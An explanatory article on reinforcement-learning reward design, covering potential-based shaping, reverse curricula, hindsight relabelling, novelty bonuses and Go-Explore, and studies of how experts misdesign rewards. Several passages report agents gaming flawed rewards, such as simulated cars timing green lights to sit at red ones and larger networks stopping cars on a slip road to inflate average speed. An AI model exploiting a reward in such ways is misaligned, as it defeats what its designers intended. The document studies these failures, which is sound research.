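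The model's answers were right 48% to 75% of the time across seven tasks, and always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. Even so, the potentials sped up learning compared with the sparse reward, though only slightly in the two tasks where the answers were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tested an existing method that adds a score learned from similar answers directly to the reward. It did about as well as the potentials in two tasks, but in three others it interfered with learning a good policy. When the answers were no better than chance, its returns were lower than those of the sparse reward.

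A further test, on opening a door, replaced the model with a program whose accuracy could be set. Learning became more efficient once accuracy reached about 60%. When every answer was wrong, the agent was slow at first but still learned the task. This is good evidence that errors in a potential mostly just delay learning, at least in tasks that the agent can sometimes solve by chance.

Potentials are harder to use when a language model is trained on groups of answers, as in GRPO. If each answer receives its total shaping reward and the end potential is zero, that total is −Φ(s₀). All the answers start from the same question, so the total is the same for the whole group, and subtracting the group's average removes it. A potential can then help only if the algorithm credits individual steps separately, or if the designer gives up the form of shaping that is guaranteed not to change which behaviour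 is best.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a proof that its reward preserves the best policies, but the reward depends on a score, q, for the quality of the model's reasoning. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 − α + αq. With α = 0.5, a model that is always right with a quality score of 0.2 earns 0.6 on average, while a model that is right only 80% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns more, 0.76. The bonus is still part of the total reward when the answer is finished, as in Grześ's example with two end states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the original ranking is preserved.

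Other papers are more careful about the conditions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires the shaping term and the return to use the same discount, and the final potential to be zero. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes potentials for individual tokens, recommends keeping the potential fixed during training. *TACO* (2026) uses a difference in potential to train models that call tools, but applies it to groups of whole attempts. It describes the theorem as a "soundness argument" for the method rather than a guarantee.

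Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately give up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. They train language models on long text-based tasks, such as household chores and science experiments. For each task, they draw up an ordered list of milestones from one successful attempt. A second model, which is not itself trained, estimates how far the agent has come, which gives a potential between 0 and 1. In tests, such models picked the right milestone about 75% of the time.

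The shaping reward uses the discount factor γ, but Zhao and colleagues add up the rewards with a smaller one, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. As with the humanoid, the mismatch leaves a direct reward for being in states with a high potential, this time γ(1 − ρ)Φ(s′) per step. Two successful attempts can now have different returns, depending on how early they made progress. The agent may therefore prefer quick early progress to a slower approach that succeeds more often.

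The method raised success rates by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over outcome-only GRPO in all six tested combinations of model and environment. It also gives each step its own credit, while outcome-only GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Some of the gain may therefore come from the finer credit rather than from the terms that don't cancel.

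## What else can make sparse rewards learnable?

A correctly built potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it still adds a term to the reward. Designers can also leave the reward sparse and use what they know about the task to choose where episodes begin, give the agent a demonstration, score old attempts against new goals, or change how the agent explores.

### Starting next to the goal

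In the corridor with resets, a robot that moves at random needs about 2,000 moves to reach cell 10 for the first time. A designer who can place the robot in any cell can shorten the search without changing the reward, which remains 1 for reaching cell 10. The designer first starts the robot in cell 9, where half of its first moves reach the goal, so it soon learns to move right. The designer then starts it in cell 8, where one correct guess takes it to a cell it has already mastered, and so on back to cell 0. If a wrong move ends the attempt, the robot makes one wrong guess per cell on average, and its ten successful walks take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 moves, for a total of about 65. With the goal 20 moves away, the total is about 230, compared with two million for random movement.

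Training can start near the reward and move the starting point back as the program improves. This creates a curriculum, a series of training tasks that runs from easy to hard. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) found that when a reward requires a chain of correct actions, this method makes training time grow with the square of the chain's length instead of exponentially. Salimans and Chen then tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. Training began near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of attempts did as well as the recording from that point on, the program moved the start further back.

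After about 50 billion frames, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. It could improve on the recording because it trained on the game's score rather than on how closely it copied the players. But it had learned the game rather narrowly, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time. The method also worked much less well on the games Gravitar and Pitfall.

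*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs only one example of the finished task, such as a key already in its lock. A simulated robot makes short series of random movements from that position, and the states it passes through become new starting points. The program keeps those from which the robot succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, because the robot learns little when it is certain to succeed or fail. With ordinary training, a robot arm fitted a ring onto a peg in about 10% of attempts and turned a key in a lock in about 2%, and it succeeded only when it started with the task nearly done. With this method, it succeeded from a wide range of more distant starting points.

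A reverse curriculum works only if the designer can put the robot in any state, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a real robot. Random movements must also be able to lead away from the finished state. A robot can pull a key back out of a lock, but if the task is to break an egg, no movement will make the egg whole again. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that the starting points from one round may also be a skewed sample, in which case the policy overfits to them or the starting points spread outwards more slowly.

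### Demonstrations and pretrained policies

A demonstration can also guide the agent's actions. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common methods: adding the recordings to the agent's own experience, training it partly to imitate the demonstrator, and rewarding it for following the demonstration. The last method is a form of reward shaping and has the same risks. Imitation doesn't change the reward, but it biases the agent towards the demonstrator's habits, including the bad ones. Salimans and Chen note that avoiding this takes many good demonstrations.

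Simulated robots can learn from sparse rewards with a single demonstration if training episodes start from states in that demonstration. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) trained agents on 14 tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, with a reward of 1 for success and nothing else. Their method starts episodes at progressively earlier points in the demonstration, then expands to the task's ordinary starting positions. With one demonstration per task, its average success rate came close to 100% within an hour, which none of the three comparison methods achieved. The results were almost as good when the method used only the recorded states, without the demonstrator's actions.

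It is hard to generalize from one recorded demonstration because a policy that has practised only near the recording earns no reward from most other starting positions. Choi and colleagues therefore choose extra starting positions close to the demonstrated one, so that the agent can gradually learn to succeed from a wider range of positions.

The order of starting points in training can matter a good deal. *Gen2Dex* (2026) teaches a robot hand using demonstrations from generated videos. The robot solved nine of ten tasks when training started at the end of each demonstration and worked backwards, five when it started at random points along the demonstration, and two when it always started at the beginning. When the poses came straight from the videos and weren't made physically valid, the hand often overlapped the object and the robot learned none of the tasks.

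*Emergent Dexterity*, however, reports that a sufficiently diverse set of starting states is enough for learning long manipulation tasks, without demonstrations or any particular order. The two results may be compatible, because the random starts in *Gen2Dex* all came from demonstrations and so probably covered far fewer situations. More diverse starts may make careful ordering unnecessary but require more simulation.

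Pretraining the policy also helps with sparse rewards, mainly by raising the initial success rate so that the agent has some successes to learn from when reinforcement learning begins. Choi and colleagues describe fine-tuning large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into actions as one way robots have reached high success rates.

This helps little when the pretrained model can't do the task at all, as with the large star graphs that Prakash and Buvanesh's language model failed on. A pretrained policy can also narrow the search. An agent mostly tries variations on what it already does, so it may never find a better solution that is quite different.

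### Easier tasks first

Designers can change the task as well as the starting point. Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the large graphs by changing the task. *Dex4D* (2026) trains a robot hand in three stages. For the first 25,000 training steps, the hand trains only with a bottle. It then must handle every type of object, and it receives five commands a second instead of 30.

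Here the curriculum works alongside a shaped reward. In the first two stages, the hand also loses reward when its palm and fingers are far from the object. The last stage removes this penalty but still rewards the hand for bringing the object closer to its target.

A curriculum can also apply to penalties, as with the walking robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes RotateIt, which phases in one of its penalties. With the full penalty from the start, the hand learned only to hold the object still.

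All of this requires the designer to know which tasks are easier and when to move on. A fixed timetable may move the agent on to harder tasks before it is ready. Salimans and Chen found that on Montezuma's Revenge it was crucial to move the starting point back according to how well the agent was doing.

### Counting a miss as a hit somewhere else

If a robot arm pushes a box to the wrong spot, the attempt counts as a complete failure under a sparse reward, but it still shows how to push a box to that spot. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this by giving the policy the goal as an input, so that one network learns to reach many goals.

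After each attempt, the program stores every move with the original goal and the reward it earned. It stores the same moves again with a different goal, such as the place where the box ended up, and recalculates the rewards, so the attempt now counts as a success. The agent trains on both sets of records. Because it uses the same network for every goal, learning to reach one spot helps it reach others. The method requires an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from moves the agent made while pursuing another goal.

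Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target pattern. A neural-network version of Q-learning solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and for 50 bits with it. Fifty bits have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. They argue that better exploration would not have helped much, because there are too many patterns to visit.

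They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a given point. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, it learned to do all three almost perfectly. The arm also learned faster when it practised many goals rather than just one, even if only one mattered. This resembles Vastola and Rajan's finding that more variety between episodes can make a sparse reward easier to learn from.

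The designer has to supply a rule that identifies which goal each state satisfies. In these tasks, the rule just returns the position of the box or puck. It would be harder to write for a goal such as "the room is tidy".

Relabelling also has limits. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) observes that when the real goals are far from the start, the chance of reaching them by random exploration falls exponentially, and the agent has only failures to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues had a similar problem with the pick-up task. At first, they could train the arm only by starting half the episodes with the box already in its grip, but they later found it was enough to put some goals on the table and others in the air. Newer methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on relabelling, but relabelling often has to be combined with a curriculum.

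Relabelling can also make risky actions look better than they are. Suppose a hard shot sends a puck to the target half of the time and to another spot otherwise, while a soft shot reaches the target 90% of the time. After 100 hard shots, the program has 50 successes in 100 records for the target. It then adds a copy of each shot, with the place where the puck stopped as the new goal. This adds 50 successes for the target but no failures, because the copied misses count as successes for the other spot. The hard shot's apparent success rate rises to 100 out of 150, or 67%, while the soft shot's rises only from 90% to 95%. The bias disappears if the same action always has the same result.

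### Rewarding the unfamiliar

A novelty bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely seen. In a small environment, the program can count visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count grows, much as UCBVI does with the actions it tries. Counting fails in a video game, where almost every image is slightly different from the last.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the count with a prediction error. A network with fixed, random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network predicts well for images like those it has trained on and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error serves as the bonus. The designer needs to know almost nothing about the task. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 8,152 points with the bonus and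 2,497 without it. Even with no reward from the game, it found more than half of the rooms on the first level.

Some earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for failing to predict what would happen next. An agent with such a bonus could get stuck watching a television showing static, because no amount of experience makes static predictable. Burda and colleagues saw the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with this kind of bonus scored only 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's actions at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it went back and forth between two rooms.

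Random network distillation avoids this problem, since the numbers to predict depend only on the current image and involve no chance. But once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed rare in its experience and therefore kept earning a bonus. The bonus also did little for long-range planning. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors and giving up the immediate reward for using them earlier, which the agent rarely did.

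A novelty bonus can hurt learning when the reward already gives good guidance. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests this in a grid with an invisible path, where stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. When the agent was rewarded only for success, one bonus raised the success rate of one type of network from 16% to 56%. When the agent was also rewarded for progress along the path, the same bonus lowered the success rate from 75% to 61%. A second bonus, given less often, made little difference in that case.

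In the same experiments, a bonus counteracted a badly timed penalty. A small penalty for each step off the path left the best policy unchanged, since a perfect agent never leaves the path. But every network learned to stay where it was safe, and none reached the goal. With either bonus, the first network's success rate recovered to about 55%.

### Going back before exploring

An agent that follows novelty bonuses can fail to return to a promising area. It uses up the bonus on the way there, and once it moves on to something else, no bonus is left to lead it back. Even if it tries to return, the random actions it takes to explore may stop it from getting there. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes both problems and proposes that the agent first return to the area without exploring, then explore from there.

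In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) developed the method further. The program keeps an archive of the states it has visited and the best route to each, treating similar states as one. It picks a state, restores the simulator to that state, takes some random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. Once it has found good routes, it uses them as demonstrations and trains a policy by working backwards from their ends, much as Salimans and Chen did. Random disturbances during this training make the policy more robust.

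Go-Explore was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward was for getting the object onto the right shelf. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Training with a novelty bonus also found none, despite using 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore needed for its search. The policies trained from the routes Go-Explore found succeeded in 99% of trials.

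The designer still supplied much knowledge about the task. The archive distinguished states by the gripper's rough position, whether it was touching or holding the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, how far the doors and latches had moved. Popov and colleagues put similar knowledge about reaching and grasping into the reward for their Lego-stacking arm. The archive used it only to organise the search, so the arm got no reward for holding the object and never putting it down.

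Montezuma's Revenge gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge is worth. All of these scores come from the version of the game that sometimes repeats actions at random:

| What the agent had besides the game's score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,497 |
| Bonus from random network distillation | 8,152 |
| One recorded game, with resets | 10,000 |
| Go-Explore, comparing shrunken images | 43,791 |
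| Go-Explore, using position, keys and level, without resets | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore, using position, keys and level, with resets | 1,731,645 |

Replacing shrunken images with a few facts about the game raised Go-Explore's score about 40-fold without any change to the reward. The comparison between methods isn't controlled, because they used different amounts of training, and the agent with the recorded game had not trained with repeated actions.

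The search stalls if the archive groups too many states together, and the archive becomes too large to search if it separates too many. A route that depended on luck may also be impossible to repeat. A physical robot can't be reset to a saved state, so it would need the version in which the agent learns to return to states in the archive.

### Do these methods avoid specification risk?

Keeping hints out of the reward can clearly help. When Florensa and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the goal to their curriculum, it made little difference on the ring task but considerably worsened results on the key task, where the arm has to insert the key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on distance, which failed on all three of their tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, probably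 because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

How well a method protects the original task depends on which part of training the added knowledge changes. Florensa and colleagues note that changing the starting states leaves the best policy the same, provided that training covers the same states as the real task. But a real network won't learn that policy perfectly, and the choice of starting states affects where it makes mistakes. Go-Explore gives no reward for reaching new states and trains its final policy on the task's own reward. Relabelling keeps the same test of success but can produce wrong estimates of the probability of success when outcomes are partly random.

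Novelty bonuses offer the least protection against specifying the wrong task because they are part of the reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that neither of the bonuses it tests is potential-based, so they may change which policy is best. One of them also resets every episode, so it doesn't fade with training. The bonus from random network distillation should shrink as images become familiar, but the agent was still jumping over skulls late in training.

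None of these methods can correct a task reward that leaves something out. Some of the routes that Go-Explore found for the robot arm placed the object gently on the shelf, while others threw it there, and the reward counted both as successes. This variety was useful to Ecoffet and colleagues because it gave them more demonstrations to train from. But anyone who wanted the arm to put away glasses would need to add a penalty for hard impacts, and that penalty could teach a clumsy arm to avoid the glasses.

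## Why are mistakes in a detailed reward hard to notice?

A detailed reward usually makes an agent learn faster, which looks like success even when the reward has lowered the best result the agent can reach. The designer rarely knows how good that result would have been without the detailed reward.

An experiment by Jaeger and colleagues shows that an early comparison of rewards can mislead. They trained simulated cars with the same algorithm on two rewards: Roach's detailed reward, which is based on a desired speed, position and orientation, and their own simpler reward, which encourages progress along the route. The algorithm adjusts its network after each batch of experience. With the standard batch size of 256, the detailed reward led to an average Driving Score of 34 and the simple one to 21, so a comparison that ended there would have favored the detailed reward. With batches of 1,024,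 the detailed reward's score fell to 2 and the simple reward's rose to 38. The simple reward later reached 64 with far more experience and still larger batches.

The fall to 2 is a failure of training and doesn't prove that the detailed reward ranks a bad driver first. On many routes the car settled into not driving at all, which earned it high rewards for position and orientation and low ones for speed. But Jaeger and colleagues also found an error in the reward. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car that waits there gets the full speed reward at every step. Lights in the simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many training runs got past this habit, but the final cars still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red one. Someone watching could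 easily mistake this for caution.

### Errors that testing leaves in place

No term in that reward mentions waiting at green lights. The habit came from a reasonable term for correct speed combined with the timing of the lights, so a designer could have read the formula term by term without finding anything wrong. Adding terms makes mistakes harder to notice, because ten terms form 45 pairs that might conflict or overlap. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists both rewards for keeping a time gap behind the car in front and penalties for a short time to collision. A car that closes in quickly on another may lose reward under both, so using them together may discourage this more than the designer intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* warns that too many terms can give the agent conflicting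 signals and obscure the main objective.

Designers mostly deal with such problems by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat until they are satisfied. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 22 had designed their latest reward this way. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching trained agents, and 15 had plotted a performance metric. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving while it still performed poorly, but only seven had changed it to close a loophole in it.

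This process removes only the errors that the tested agent reveals. A weak agent may never find a flaw that a better one would exploit. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for testing. If so, the agent most able to exploit the reward is trained after the designer has stopped changing it.

### Thirty experts and a very small task

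Booth and colleagues watched 30 people from four US research universities design a reward for a task simple enough that the researchers could check every answer. They included 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates, and all 30 had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning in depth.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step, but only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, which returns with 10% probability at each step. The metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

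Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, which can be written as

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the metric exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Participants also chose the algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, saw the metric plotted as their agents trained, and could win a bonus if their agent finished in the top ten.

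Even so, 97% of them shaped the reward. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the metric as the best policy for the sparse reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, where the walk between them was longest, only 14 did. The computer picked a new layout each time a participant trained an agent, so whether someone saw a reward fail depended partly on luck.

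Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The ranking is sensible, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking.

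Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest walk in the smaller of the study's two grids. Walking there earns the agent 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It can then eat for about ten steps before its thirst returns, which earns 10, but it loses 9 walking back thirsty. The whole trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, while staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4. The best policy for this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

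Another participant saw this danger and said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. With the food three steps away, a similar trip earns about 0.7 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying at the water. With the food nine steps away, the trip earns about 0.5 per step, and only if the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, which happens on 39% of trips. A test in the easy layout would therefore not have revealed that the reward is wrong in the hard one. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up.

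Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one algorithm that it works poorly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had passed over a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one of these algorithms and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2. The figure of 15 probably overstates the problem, because a difference of four steps per episode with any one of the three algorithms was enough to count.

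The study covers one grid world and one hour of work, so the 47% is not an error rate for professional projects. Engineers usually have more time, but they also have more than four numbers to choose and often have no exact metric to check the result against.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a related study in which practitioners chose between reward functions that others had written. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the better one 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with human rankings of behaviour, the average rose to 93%. The practitioners could evidently use good information about a reward, but many could not get it from the formula alone.

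### The best reward depends on who is learning

Booth and colleagues tested overfitting more systematically by letting each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed combinations that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward and setting, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and added up the steps without hunger, then ranked the rewards.

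Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking of the rewards. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. A reward that beat another at 0.99 also beat it at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode at 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. Other changes to the discount factor gave correlations of 0.04 and 0.12, and a change to the learning rate gave 0.11.

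A second comparison used four learning algorithms and 107 rewards that participants had written, all valid in easy layouts. Five of the six correlations between algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13. The highest, 0.25, was between PPO and A2C, two methods that train neural networks. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse one.

These correlations may exaggerate how unstable the rankings are. Each ranking averages only ten runs per reward, and random variation between runs pushes a correlation towards zero. The discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, as it did for the robot that went back and forth in the corridor. But when Booth and colleagues reran the rewards with the largest differences, 1,000 times each in the Q-learning experiments, the differences remained. A designer who compares several rewards using one algorithm therefore learns which reward suits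 that algorithm with those settings. If a colleague later changes the algorithm, the tests may no longer be a good guide to the reward.

### An audit of driving research

Knox and colleagues examined rewards that researchers had spent much more than an hour on. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

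| Check | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain hints without a guarantee that they are safe? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Has the agent learned to exploit a loophole? | The rally car that kept to the middle of the track |
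| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | A reward without passenger comfort permits harsh acceleration |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of the 10 papers studied in detail |

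Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, but only two acknowledged it. None of the eight separated the shaping hints from the task's own reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. Most also compared agents on other measures without reporting return. If such an agent crashes often, a reader can't tell whether it learned poorly or successfully maximized a flawed reward.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. But in seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, the reward for driving halfway exceeded the penalty for the crash.

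The third check is to calculate how often a car could crash and still score as well as a parked one. Knox and colleagues compared these crash rates with estimated rates for American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. Under even the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for the drunk teenagers would score higher than a parked one.

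*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward simple enough to check by hand. A simulated car gets 1 for reaching a goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Without discounting, a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes and goes no further scores −0.75, which is the right order. But a car that reaches its goal on three trips out of seven and crashes on the other four averages 0, the same as the parked car. The episode continues after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than the parked car.

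A reward that fails these checks can still produce a car that rarely crashes. A drive without a collision still scores highest here, so a skilled agent may have no reason to crash. The low collision penalty matters when the agent can't avoid every collision, or when it can save time by taking a risk.

### Won't a heavy crash penalty stop the car from learning?

Researchers set crash penalties so low because a high penalty can teach an unskilled car to stay parked, and it then never gets the practice that would make it safe.

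Comparisons in *DriveMind* (2025) partly support this. Two agents whose only reward was a penalty of 1 for each collision learned to drive at nearly zero speed. This is weak evidence about heavy penalties because, without a reward for progress, standing still was the best policy however large the penalty. An agent that was also rewarded for driving forward is more relevant. Its large safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

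Knox and colleagues reply that the objection comes from confusing the task with the training method. A penalty that discourages crashes without making the car stop has to rise as the car's driving improves, but how bad a crash is doesn't depend on the car's skill. They recommend writing down the true penalty first, then either starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well or phasing the penalty in, as with the walking robots. The agent then finishes training on the right task, provided that driving is still the best-scoring choice for a skilled car under the full penalty.

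Jaeger and colleagues instead penalize a collision mainly by ending the episode. They kept the extra penalty at 1 so that it wouldn't discourage the agent from starting to drive early in training. A full route earns 100, so a car that crashes halfway can score 49, while a parked car scores 0. Their reward therefore fails the second check, although a perfect drive still scores highest.

The simulator's own Driving Score also wrongly ranks a car that crashes halfway above a parked car, which scores 0. A designer who checks a reward only against this metric wouldn't notice that the reward has the same error.

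### What driving research does now

The motion-planning survey, which discusses the audit, reports that researchers still typically build a reward by adding up weighted terms. It acknowledges the theoretical case against shaping but says that shaping still works in practice, and it recommends that designers examine the side effects carefully. Some newer systems use a language model to write the reward and revise it after each round of training. This may save effort, but it is still trial and error and has the same main weakness.

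*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead multiplies progress by factors for lane position, direction, speed, comfort and distance from danger, each at least 0.1. Poor driving therefore reduces the reward for progress but can't make it negative. The system scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and any stretch with a collision scores −5 regardless of progress. Within a single stretch, a crash therefore scores lower than standing still, but over a whole drive, progress in earlier stretches could still outweigh the 5-point penalty.

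Some researchers vary the crash penalty deliberately. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) trains many simulated cars together and gives each a different penalty, so that the roads contain different kinds of drivers. A car receives 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and loses C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another car at speed v, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with C = 0.1 loses 0.2, which is less than it gains from one waypoint, and a car with C = 0.9 loses 1.8. Each car's network receives its C as an input, so the penalty is clearly a setting the designer can change. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* does something similar with a weight between 0 and 3.

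### Stronger agents, worse results

If testing finds only the errors that the current agent reveals, a stronger agent should reveal more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, the video game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. In each, they defined a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and trained agents on a proxy, a slightly different reward. They built nine proxies and enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

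| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
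| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases they also earned less true reward, and in four of those the change was abrupt.

One of the sudden changes happened in a task where cars join a highway from a slip road. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Average speed went up because the highway traffic kept moving and greatly outnumbered the stopped cars. But the average commute got much longer because the people in the stopped cars didn't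 arrive.

A designer who tested this reward with a small network would have seen sensible merging. Slightly larger networks would have given little warning, because the behaviour changed all at once. Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they made agents stronger in other ways. In Riverraid, with a proxy reward that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks had not lowered the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

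The proxies weren't obviously bad, because in most cases they still had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even in the behaviour of trained agents that did badly on the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their choices with those of a trusted agent. They scored each of three detectors by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one. Random guessing would score 50%. The best scores were near 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tests.

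Pan and colleagues constructed the errors themselves, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as worse only because early restrictions are politically unpopular. In the insulin case, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit at $1,350, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would probably still choose this treatment, even though it cost more overall. The traffic failures are more convincing, since hardly anyone would want cars to stop on the slip road forever.

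### When does more training start to do harm?

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law doesn't predict when the harm begins or explain why the measure works well at first.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a car's true reward is x, its progress, but its designer also pays for y, the time it spends near the centre of its lane. The proxy is x + y. A beginner can improve at both, so training raises x and y together. Eventually the car reaches the limit of what is possible, say

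x + y/2 = 1.5

Suppose the car reaches x = 1 and y = 1, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 1. From then on, each additional unit of y means losing half a unit of x. Moving to x = 0.5 and y = 2 raises the proxy to 2.5 and halves the true reward. If each additional unit of y meant losing two units of x instead, the agent would have no reason to make this trade. Whether the hint does harm therefore depends on what the road and the car make possible, which the reward formula doesn't include.

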